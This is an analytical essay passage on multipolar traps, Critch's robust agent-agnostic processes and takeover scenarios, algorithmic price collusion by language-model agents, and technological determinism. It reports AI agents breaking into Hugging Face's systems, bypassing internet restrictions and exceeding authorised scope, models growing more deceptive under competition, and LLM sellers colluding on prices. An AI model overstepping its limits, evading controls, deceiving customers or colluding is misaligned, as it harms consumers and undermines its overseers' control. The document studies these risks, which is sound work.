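Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that real competition is rarely like this. He goes through Alexander's fourteen scenarios and describes what usually happens instead. Most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on their armed forces. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Scientists compete for publications, yet many have worked together to expose poor statistics. Alexander also imagined coffee growers secretly using a toxic pesticide to raise their yields, and Mowshowitz replies that poisons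 don't keep turning up in coffee.

Some of these examples are better evidence for Alexander's remedy than against his diagnosis. Food-safety law is one reason coffee is not poisonous, and such a law changes the competitors' payoffs. But Mowshowitz is right that a competitor who could gain by sacrificing something won't necessarily do so. An analyst who suspects a trap should look for spare profit, customers who care about what would be sacrificed, and laws or customs that already restrain the competitors.

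Mowshowitz limits his argument to the shorter term and concedes that it would fail against an artificial general intelligence or another very powerful optimiser. Alexander had argued that spare resources and physical limits protect human values only for a while, because better technology uses up the resources and overcomes the limits. They therefore disagree mostly about the present and about how pessimistic people should be now.

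*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives some evidence that competitive pressure can make language models more deceptive. El and Zou optimised models to win customers, voters and online audiences in simulated competitions. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

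These results suggest that a seller might gain by letting its model deceive people, which would make *b* greater than *c*. To show a trap, a researcher would also have to find that sellers earn less when all of them deceive than when none does. Sellers aren't trapped if deception only moves money to them from customers, even though it harms the customers.

### Cases that only look like traps

A shared resource is not enough to make a trap. The farmers of Törbel shared a pasture, but their rules removed the gain from overgrazing. An analyst who calls every commons a trap may recommend replacing local rules that already work.

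A selection effect can produce the same pattern. Suppose no lender changed its policy, but those with reviewers went bankrupt and new lenders with the AI model took their place. The region would again have ten lenders and no reviewers. But the new lenders might be content, and an agreement among them would be pointless if none wanted reviewers. A licence that required every lender to employ some reviewers would be more useful, because it would change which lenders could survive. The analyst can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the same firms changed their policy or different firms replaced them. Functional explanation, which explains why such a pattern persists by pointing to its effects, requires further evidence.

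Sometimes one powerful actor creates the pressure. If the vendor gave a large discount only to lenders that dismissed their reviewers, most of *b* might come from the vendor's contract. A regulator could remove that part by banning the condition. In this case, the one-agent test would identify the vendor.

Actors may also harm themselves without knowing it. Canada was already setting quotas for its northern cod fishery in the 1980s, but government scientists had overestimated the number of cod, so the quotas were too high. The fishery collapsed, and the government closed it in 1992. Alexander's FAQ cites the collapse as a coordination failure that strict government quotas could have prevented. The fishermen did have a reason to keep fishing, but better enforcement of the existing quotas would not have saved the cod.

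Finally, an actor may be doing what it wants. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that sweatshop owners who pay little and neglect safety may just not care much about their workers. If they would behave the same way without competitors, competition doesn't explain their behaviour.

### AI developers in 2026

Leaders of AI companies often say that they would prefer to be more careful but can't risk falling behind. Nobody outside the companies can measure *b* and *c* directly, but the companies' behaviour in 2026 provides some evidence. The analyst should test one kind of decision at a time, because a delayed release, a paused training run and a visit from inspectors have different drawbacks for a company.

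Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits a multipolar trap, since a company that pauses alone falls behind while its rivals create much the same risk. But it also fits a stag hunt, in which a company would pause if it trusted its rivals to do the same, but goes ahead because it doubts they will. The policy change can't distinguish between the two because it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its rivals paused too. It does suggest that the gain from going ahead depends on how close the nearest rival is.

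The pauses later in the year fit neither pattern well. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

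OpenAI went further in September, pausing training more broadly because an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

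In a trap, a company would go ahead whatever its rivals did, while in a stag hunt it would hold back if it knew they were being careful too. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paused mainly because their own systems had caused trouble. A developer that can't contain its agents may face lawsuits and investigations and lose customers. Here *c* was probably greater than *b*, so each company had its own reason to stop. But the August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would give up a lasting advantage.

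The public calls for a slower pace look more like a stag hunt, in which each company wants to be careful if the others are. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. The evaluators could give each company some assurance that the others are being careful.

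A company in a trap has good reason to make the same speeches, because it gains when its rivals slow down. Mike would have been happy for every other farmer to use a filter. The offer to admit evaluators is better evidence than a speech, but a company can admit them without slowing down.

OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026), is more consistent with a trap. A company that doesn't expect voluntary promises to last has a reason to want penalties that apply to every company, including itself. It may also want rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford to follow.

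Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). In the formula's terms, he was suggesting that *c* already exceeds *b* for each company. That may be true for harms that would fall on the developer, but it is much less likely for harms that fall mostly on other people, which a developer has less reason to prevent.

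It is also unclear whether the developers would be worse off if they all raced. If each expects large profits even then, they are like the two lenders that both end at plus 1 while their borrowers bear the cost. Helping them coordinate would then achieve little, because they would have no shared loss to avoid. Governments would instead have to make them pay for the harm to others.

The evaluators could provide better evidence than any of these statements by confirming to a company that its rivals have slowed down and observing how it responds. If the company slows down too, it probably needed only assurance. If it tries to pull ahead instead, more assurance won't help, and someone will have to change what it gains by racing.

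## Testing whether an outcome depends on who the actors are

After a disaster, people often ask whether wiser executives or better software would have prevented it. An analyst can test this by picturing other actors in the same positions and working out whether the result would change. The analyst can't use the formula for a multipolar trap for this, because it takes each actor's gains and losses as given, and other actors might have valued the same things differently.

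AI researcher Andrew Critch named this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and that walker soon rejoins them. It is agent-agnostic because the people behind follow whoever is in front, so it doesn't matter much who leads.

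Critch thinks that a robust process probably has a control loop, which uses feedback to bring the process back when it goes off course. In the example, a walker who falls behind notices and hurries to catch up. Because of this, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to keep one person away from it. Critch suspects that some dangers from AI are similar, so that fixing or shutting down one company's system would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions for everyone. Not all RAAPs are harmful, and he admires organisations whose routines keep dangerous work safe whoever is on duty.

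### The Production Web and the Flash War

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins with software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions and close deals faster, and the others fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Regulators can't follow their transactions, and their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

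In another version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the original, the companies abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies, but in a third version some banks keep up by automating themselves. Governments in the third version demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. In a much faster version, the actors are software organisations instead of companies. They trade in a digital currency and begin covering the Earth with factories early in the second year. In every version, competition rewards whoever produces faster, people lose control to machines, and humanity dies out.

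In the Flash War, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if attacked. In one version, each country's system retaliates automatically. In the other, officials monitor the system under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. Either way, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Adding people doesn't change the outcome, because their orders are to do what the machine would have done. Critch accepts that more reliable detection would make such a war less likely. But the mutual threats are also an essential cause, so he thinks the same event can be both an accident and a RAAP.

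These stories illustrate the idea, but they can't show that any real process is robust, because their author decided how each version ends. Real officials sometimes depart from their role. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An analyst who claims that a human in the loop would make no difference has to explain why that person would believe the alarm and obey orders.

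### A substitution test

Critch did not set out a procedure, but his examples suggest one:

1. Name the roles in the process, such as lender, vendor and regulator.
2. Replace whoever holds each role with someone else who could realistically hold it, one at a time and then everyone in the role at once.
3. Remove one actor without replacing it.
4. If the result stays the same, find the loop that restores it.
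5. Work out what would break the loop, and who could do that.

The replacements have to be realistic because almost any outcome would change if perfectly selfless people ran every company. Replacing everyone in a role at once can also show that a harm depends on the kind of actor involved, even if it counts as structural under the one-agent test. In the lending case, for example, replacing one of the ten lenders with a customer-owned lender that cared about refused applicants would have made little difference, but if such lenders replaced all ten, they might all keep their reviewers.

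The table applies the test to the two harms in the lending case. Each change happens before any lender has bought the model.

| Change | Do the lenders dismiss their reviewers? | Do they all refuse the same people? |
|---|---|---|
| One lender gets new owners, who also want profit | Yes | Yes |
| All ten lenders get such owners | Yes | Yes |
| One lender closes | Yes, the other nine do | Yes, the other nine do |
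| Another vendor takes over and sells everyone one model | Yes | Yes |
| Another vendor takes over and trains a different model for each lender | Yes | Probably not |
| The vendor closes and nobody replaces it | No | No |

New owners would face the same choice as the old ones, and buying the model would still be profitable, so the outcome doesn't depend on who owns the lenders. It does depend on who runs the vendor, because one vendor's choices affect all ten lenders. Since an outcome can depend on who fills some roles but not others, an analyst should report the result for each role and each harm.

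The last row may not stay true for long. Ten lenders that would each gain from such a model are an attractive market, so another vendor might well enter it. To check whether this loop exists, the analyst would have to find out how much a rival model would cost to build and whether anyone else has the data.

The best intervention depends on the harm. Requiring each lender to use a differently trained model would address only the identical refusals, while a charge large enough to cancel the gain from switching would prevent both harms.

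### Evidence from pricing

Researchers can test substitutions experimentally with pricing software. They rerun the same market with different algorithms as sellers and compare the prices. They usually measure these against the competitive price, at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would choose.

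Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts. After a cut, the sellers charged less for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

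Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that choose such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect. In their working paper, they report that adoption raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but they rose by 28% if both did.

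High margins therefore fail the substitution test in these two-station markets, because replacing one adopter with a station that sets prices the old way removes the effect. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one outside developer, a2i Systems. If both stations in a pair used it, the higher margins might also depend on that vendor, as the identical refusals do in the lending case.

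In a more recent study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents acted as sellers and set prices in 42 runs of 300 rounds each. Each agent could see both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits. The instructions told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they collude. Half the runs used instructions that stressed profit again, and the other half used instructions that mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets of instructions, and the profit-focused agents together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

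When a rival cut or raised its price, the agents tended to do the same. To test whether concern about price wars helped keep prices high, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence of a loop, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and left the rest of the market alone.

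A February 2026 repeat of the profit-focused runs with GPT-5.2 produced an average price of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, so the effect persisted when a much more capable model replaced GPT-4. It also persisted when the two sellers had different instructions, but the profit-focused agent then charged less than it did against another profit-focused agent, and its more aggressive rival earned more. A seller facing a profit-focused rival therefore has a reason to choose aggressive instructions, which weakens the loop.

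Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, came closest to a full substitution test. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They started with two "patient" agents, instructed to maximise long-term profit, and then varied the sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language-model agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model than the other | 21% |
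| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Pairs of Q-learning algorithms and pairs of language models can both reach high prices, but a mixed pair stays close to the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learning algorithm can't interpret the pricing patterns a language model uses to try to establish cooperation. Similar prices in two separate markets, each with only one kind of seller, therefore don't meet the substitution test, which requires replacing one seller within a market and checking that the loop still works. In this experiment, high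 prices persisted when the model size changed but not when the kind of algorithm changed.

The way a firm sets up its agent can matter as well. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one gets all the customers. They first ran all 28 pairings of seven conventional learning algorithms, including each algorithm against itself. After ten million rounds, prices had settled near the competitive level in 25 of the pairings. Two language-model agents kept prices high when each saw a raw record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when each agent instead saw a summary of its own profits and, every 25 rounds, issued a set of probabilities from which the program drew its prices.

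A mixed market may not stay mixed. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents earned more than conventional algorithms that learn slowly from their own profits. A firm using such an algorithm therefore has a reason to switch to a language model. If all its competitors do the same, the low prices of the mixed market could rise. The advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that also use rivals' prices, so firms may have less reason to switch in markets where they can easily see what others charge. Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale studies of real markets.

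Agents can also cooperate in other ways. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes language-model agents that competed by choosing quantities of several products and divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, but real agents may be able to exchange messages. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business.

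### Would aligned companies act differently?

Critch's versions of the Production Web vary which jobs companies automate first and how banks respond, but not how well the AI systems serve their owners. In the main story, the systems have goals that come from their training and that nobody fully understands. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what would happen if the systems were aligned. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and produce as much as it could, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked when such a company would start using its resources against its owners' interests. If food and oxygen ran short, he expected it to work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity.

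Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, an automated chief executive consults the board regularly at first. The board then finds that these meetings make the company slower than its competitors, so it tells the system to act without them, even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment.

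That part of the dispute is largely about how to use a word. They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95%. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his argument stronger. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he thought small early advantages could add up as companies and countries copied whichever competitors had given up the most human control.

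Another participant doubted that governments would let this happen, since major powers regulate companies for much less serious reasons and aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Both figures are his personal judgements from 2021.

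Aligned systems might also be less competent than their owners believe. One participant described a Flash War in which AI advisers sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats because neither they nor the leaders they serve foresee the result. The reply was that an AI system powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that danger. But leaders might trust a system before it was that capable, especially if they feared the other side was about to do the same.

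The outcome of the Production Web may well not depend on which companies take part or which jobs they automate first, but Critch did not show that it is independent of how well AI systems serve their owners. Some readers also thought the essay distracted from the largest dangers, which they believed involve agency, such as an AI system pursuing harmful goals of its own. Critch presents focusing on agents and focusing on the process as complementary, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. Someone focused on agents would try to give each one strong preferences against human extinction, while someone focused on the process would try to reduce competitive pressure and help companies cooperate.

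Rohin Shah thought that failures of alignment and coordination both made the story more plausible, and that fixing either would make it no longer very plausible. If he is right, researchers can reasonably ask which is easier to fix. Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want their systems to follow instructions, so he encouraged new researchers to study cooperation. Christiano expected work on alignment to achieve more.

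The stories also rely on very efficient markets. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. This could make the loop slow or weak, though it doesn't rule the loop out. An analyst can check by measuring how quickly companies that don't automate lose business. If a lender that kept its reviewers could survive for decades, supervisors would have plenty of time to act.

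### When cooperation is the problem

Critch's remedy of more cooperation has a drawback, because sellers can also cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Later work on groups of AI agents treats such cooperation as a separate danger. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways such groups can fail. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes collusion as undesired cooperation between AI agents.

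Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors. One is selection pressures, which resemble the competitive loop in the Production Web. Another is emergent agency, the possibility that a group of agents acts like a single agent. Critch avoided treating RAAPs as agents because he expected that to cause confusion.

An intervention that prevents one of these failures can encourage another. Sharing more information may help agents coordinate, but it can also help sellers keep prices high. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one seller less access to past prices cut the price rise from 22% to 7%. A supervisor of the ten lenders would face the same difficulty. If the lenders met to agree to all keep their reviewers, which would help the roofer, they could also use the meeting to fix the interest rate he pays.

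## Judging how far a technology's course is open to choice

In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if people could do it elegantly, but that without a coordinated global slowdown, development will continue at great speed. Many structural arguments similarly assume that nobody can stop a development or change its course. An analyst who accepts this assumption rules out remedies that rely on restraint, which would be wasted effort if the assumption is true but may be the best option if it is false.

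Technological determinism combines the claim that technology follows its own course with the claim that technology shapes society more than society shapes it. Only the first claim supports the view that a technology's course is inevitable. Someone can believe that smartphones have transformed childhood and still think that parliaments could have kept them out of schools.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so, since a legislator who thinks it is unavoidable has no reason to regulate its arrival. Many scholars consider such beliefs bad for democracy, and Dotson (2015) examined how daily experience leads citizens to hold them.

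### Technology that seems to run itself

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the bleakest account in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method that people choose for its efficiency, including office routines and propaganda as well as machines. He called technique self-augmenting because it grows without anyone directing it, as thousands of specialists make small improvements that others combine, and because it creates problems that people solve with more technique. When cars fill a city's streets, for example, the city installs traffic lights, then adds software to time them, then hires specialists to protect the software from hackers.

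In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways people lose control of technology. In "reverse adaptation", they adjust their goals to suit the means they have. A school might buy a reading test to find out how well its pupils read, and a few years later treat a good score as the purpose of teaching them. In "technological drift", many people pursue limited aims and the side effects add up to a change that nobody chose.

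Winner's two ideas explain why nobody steered the technology, but they don't show that nobody could have. The school's head can notice what has happened and drop the test. Ellul's account is harder to use because almost any attempt to regain control, such as a safety inspection, would count as another technique.

### Whether inventions come in a fixed order

The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that societies that develop technology for production do so in roughly the same order, and can't reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. First, different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Second, big leaps are rare. For example, nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, many scientists would be willing to predict, decades ahead and in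 general terms, what technology will be able to do.

Heilbroner argued that the order in which technologies appear depends on what inventors know and what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large iron cylinders that fitted their pistons closely. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton still found that fit hard to achieve in the eighteenth century.

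Heilbroner admitted that none of this was proof. The order in which technologies develop also doesn't force a society to take the next step, or to take it in a particular way. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and England, but the method took hold in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular period, when markets and science have released technical change but the institutions that could guide it are still rudimentary. In his view, technology seems unstoppable partly because public control is weak.

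Simultaneous invention is still useful evidence about what one company's restraint would achieve. If several companies are close to the same step and one holds back, another will probably take it. But simultaneous invention is little evidence of what would happen if all of them had to follow the same rule.

### How much choice there is, and when

A history that starts from the winning design can make that design look like the only possible one. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed this in 1984 with the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it too dangerous to ride, so the groups wanted different improvements. When air-filled tyres appeared around 1890, their makers presented them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists laughed at the tyres until riders using them started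 winning races. Most people agreed only after those wins that the low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres was the better machine.

Pinch and Bijker called technology "socially constructed". According to The New Atlantis (2015), scholars in this tradition hold that institutions, politics and culture shape technology and that technology also shapes them. They don't claim that people can build whatever they like.

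Some examples against technological inevitability prove less than they seem to. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS. Betamax's loss shows that the choice of format was open, but households got video recorders anyway.

The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* places the historian Thomas Hughes between determinism and social constructivism. Hughes studied the growth of electric power. In Victorian England, nervous small-town councils delayed electrification for many years, according to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*. Once a power system was large, however, it had expensive plants, and engineers' careers depended on it, as did lenders, suppliers and customers. Hughes called the resulting inertia "momentum". People can still redirect a system with momentum, but doing so takes far more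 money and political effort than it would have at the start.

David Collingridge described the difficulty this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know which effects will matter. By the time they know, change is expensive and slow. In the lending case, a supervisor might see only cheaper loans in the first year. Five years later, the roofer's problem would be obvious, but the reviewers would have found other work. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. The supervisor could require each lender to keep two reviewers until the effects are clearer. This would cost money every year, but much less than rebuilding a profession.

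### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, who later helped to develop the structural perspective on AI risk, tried to recover what was useful in determinism. For *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he reviewed 60 works from three leading journals and concluded that scholars mostly used the term to dismiss other people's claims. He proposed treating determinism as a family of claims that put more emphasis than usual on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society, and the older positions differ on both.

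| | Does technology follow its own course? | Does it shape society? |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul | Almost entirely | Almost entirely |
| Winner | Often, because people fail to steer it | Yes, partly by changing what people want |
| Heilbroner | Its order does, roughly, but its uses don't | Strongly at work, less clearly in politics |
| Hughes | More so as a system grows | Yes, and more so as a system grows |
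| Pinch and Bijker | No, social groups settle the design | Yes, but society shapes it too |

Dafoe argued that determinists and constructivists can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of the analysis. A historian studying one bicycle workshop sees quarrels and accidents, while one comparing continents over two centuries sees nearly all of them adopt factories and electricity. It may therefore be fairly safe to claim that somebody will build very capable AI this century, but quite wrong to claim that a particular company has to release a particular model in October.

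He then proposed a mechanism that could produce the large-scale pattern, which he called military–economic adaptationism. It works roughly as follows:

1. Societies adopt different technologies and organise themselves around them in different ways.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military power.
3. Societies that have them conquer or outgrow the others, or frighten the others into copying them.
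4. The societies that remain increasingly share whatever brings wealth and power, even if none of them wanted it.

Unlike Ellul's technique, this process depends on how hard societies compete, so they have room to choose where competition is weak. Dafoe treats the mechanism as a special case of a broader theory of selection that also includes mild forms of constructivism.

The argument becomes circular if the only evidence that a technology brings an advantage is that the societies using it survived. An analyst needs separate evidence of the advantage, such as output per worker or the results of battles.

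### Four questions about a claim of inevitability

An analyst should first write down what supposedly can't be avoided, who supposedly can't avoid it, and by when it is supposed to happen. The analyst can then ask four questions based on Dafoe's mechanism and Hughes's concept of momentum.

1. How strong is the advantage over those who abstain? A technology may be a great improvement on the past and still give its users little power over others.
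2. How quickly do abstainers lose their place? Suppose two countries have equal economies, and one forgoes a technology that would have raised its yearly growth from 2% to 3%. It would take about 71 years to fall to half its rival's size. If the technology would have raised growth to 7%, it would take about 14 years. Diplomats who need ten years to negotiate a treaty have plenty of time in the first case and very little in the second.
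3. Can others verify compliance? Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has only limited means of enforcement. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years.
4. How much have people already sunk into the technology? Money counts here, and so do careers, laws and habits.

The answers can offset one another. A state may forgo a very powerful weapon if an ally will protect it and inspectors can watch its neighbours.

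### Three attempts at restraint

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that limiting the spread took an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the limits were enforceable at least partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. Even a country that had already invested in building weapons could give them up, as South Africa did when it dismantled six around 1990.

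The US government also tried to restrict encryption software. It controlled exports, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

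Tokugawa Japan is the most famous case of a society that supposedly gave up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, and Japanese warlords soon used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gun-making under their control and let it dwindle, while the samurai returned to the sword. The historian Conrad Totman objected that the demand for guns fell because the civil wars had ended. David Howell later showed that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals.

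| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Firearms in Tokugawa Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Very large in war | Large for online trade | Small after the civil wars |
| Loss for abstainers | Slow for states with a strong ally | Fast for software companies with foreign rivals | Little until 1853 |
| Verification | Possible, because enrichment needs special plants | Very hard, because anyone can copy software | Possible for the main gunsmiths, harder in villages |
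| Already sunk | Much in the nuclear states, little elsewhere | More each year as online trade grew | Much, but the wars that required it were over |
| Result | Has mostly held | Failed | Disputed |

Even on Perrin's reading, Japan had no serious military rival during the long peace. Foreign competition returned when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan quickly acquired modern weapons. The case supports Dafoe's point about conditions, but it is poor evidence that a country can give up a decisive weapon while its rivals keep theirs.

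### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people and institutions kept control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and expect the last two to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners had redesigned whole buildings around it. If AI spreads as slowly, governments have time to respond.

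Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to cut safety as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all raced while other people suffered the harm, and regulation ended the races by making the companies pay for it. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo moved ahead, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because social harms are hard to trace to a product. The roofer's trouble is also hard to trace, so their optimism applies better to crashes than to many structural harms.

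Rodriguez (2026) sets out the opposing view in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. In effect, it is that developers are caught in a multipolar trap, competing every week for customers, investors and researchers. She points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that companies have some room to slow down, though only for weeks.

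The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Rodriguez is concerned with developing models and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly with using them. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly from deployment, so the pace of development matters less to them. The break-in at Hugging Face is a serious problem for this view, because it happened during an evaluation, where slow adoption offered no protection. *AI is not normal technology* adds that effects that start gradually needn't stay gradual.

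Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where Dafoe's mechanism might be strongest. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that countries are competing more to adopt it well than to outspend one another. He expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed.

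In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because it has no bottleneck like uranium and rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by helping hospitals find security holes and screening orders for synthetic DNA. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* suggests that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, since a handful of companies produce them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but think that models anyone can download limit their effect.

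Short leads can both weaken and strengthen the incentive to race. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (November 2026) estimates that the first company with a fully self-improving model might be only a month or two ahead, so the prize may be smaller than the companies believe. But a company that pauses can lose its lead just as quickly. The column also describes the kind of momentum Hughes described, because companies have already spent huge sums on computing and are under pressure to find revenue soon.

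The direction of AI may be more open to choice than its speed. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) criticise an "implicit technological determinism" in Silicon Valley, the assumption that AI naturally leads to replacing workers. They argue that researchers could do much more to build systems that help people work, and they blame the current bias towards automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. Their argument, like Pinch and Bijker's, is about which design will be adopted. An employer under pressure to cut costs may still prefer the design that replaces staff, so the argument depends on whether systems that help workers are profitable.

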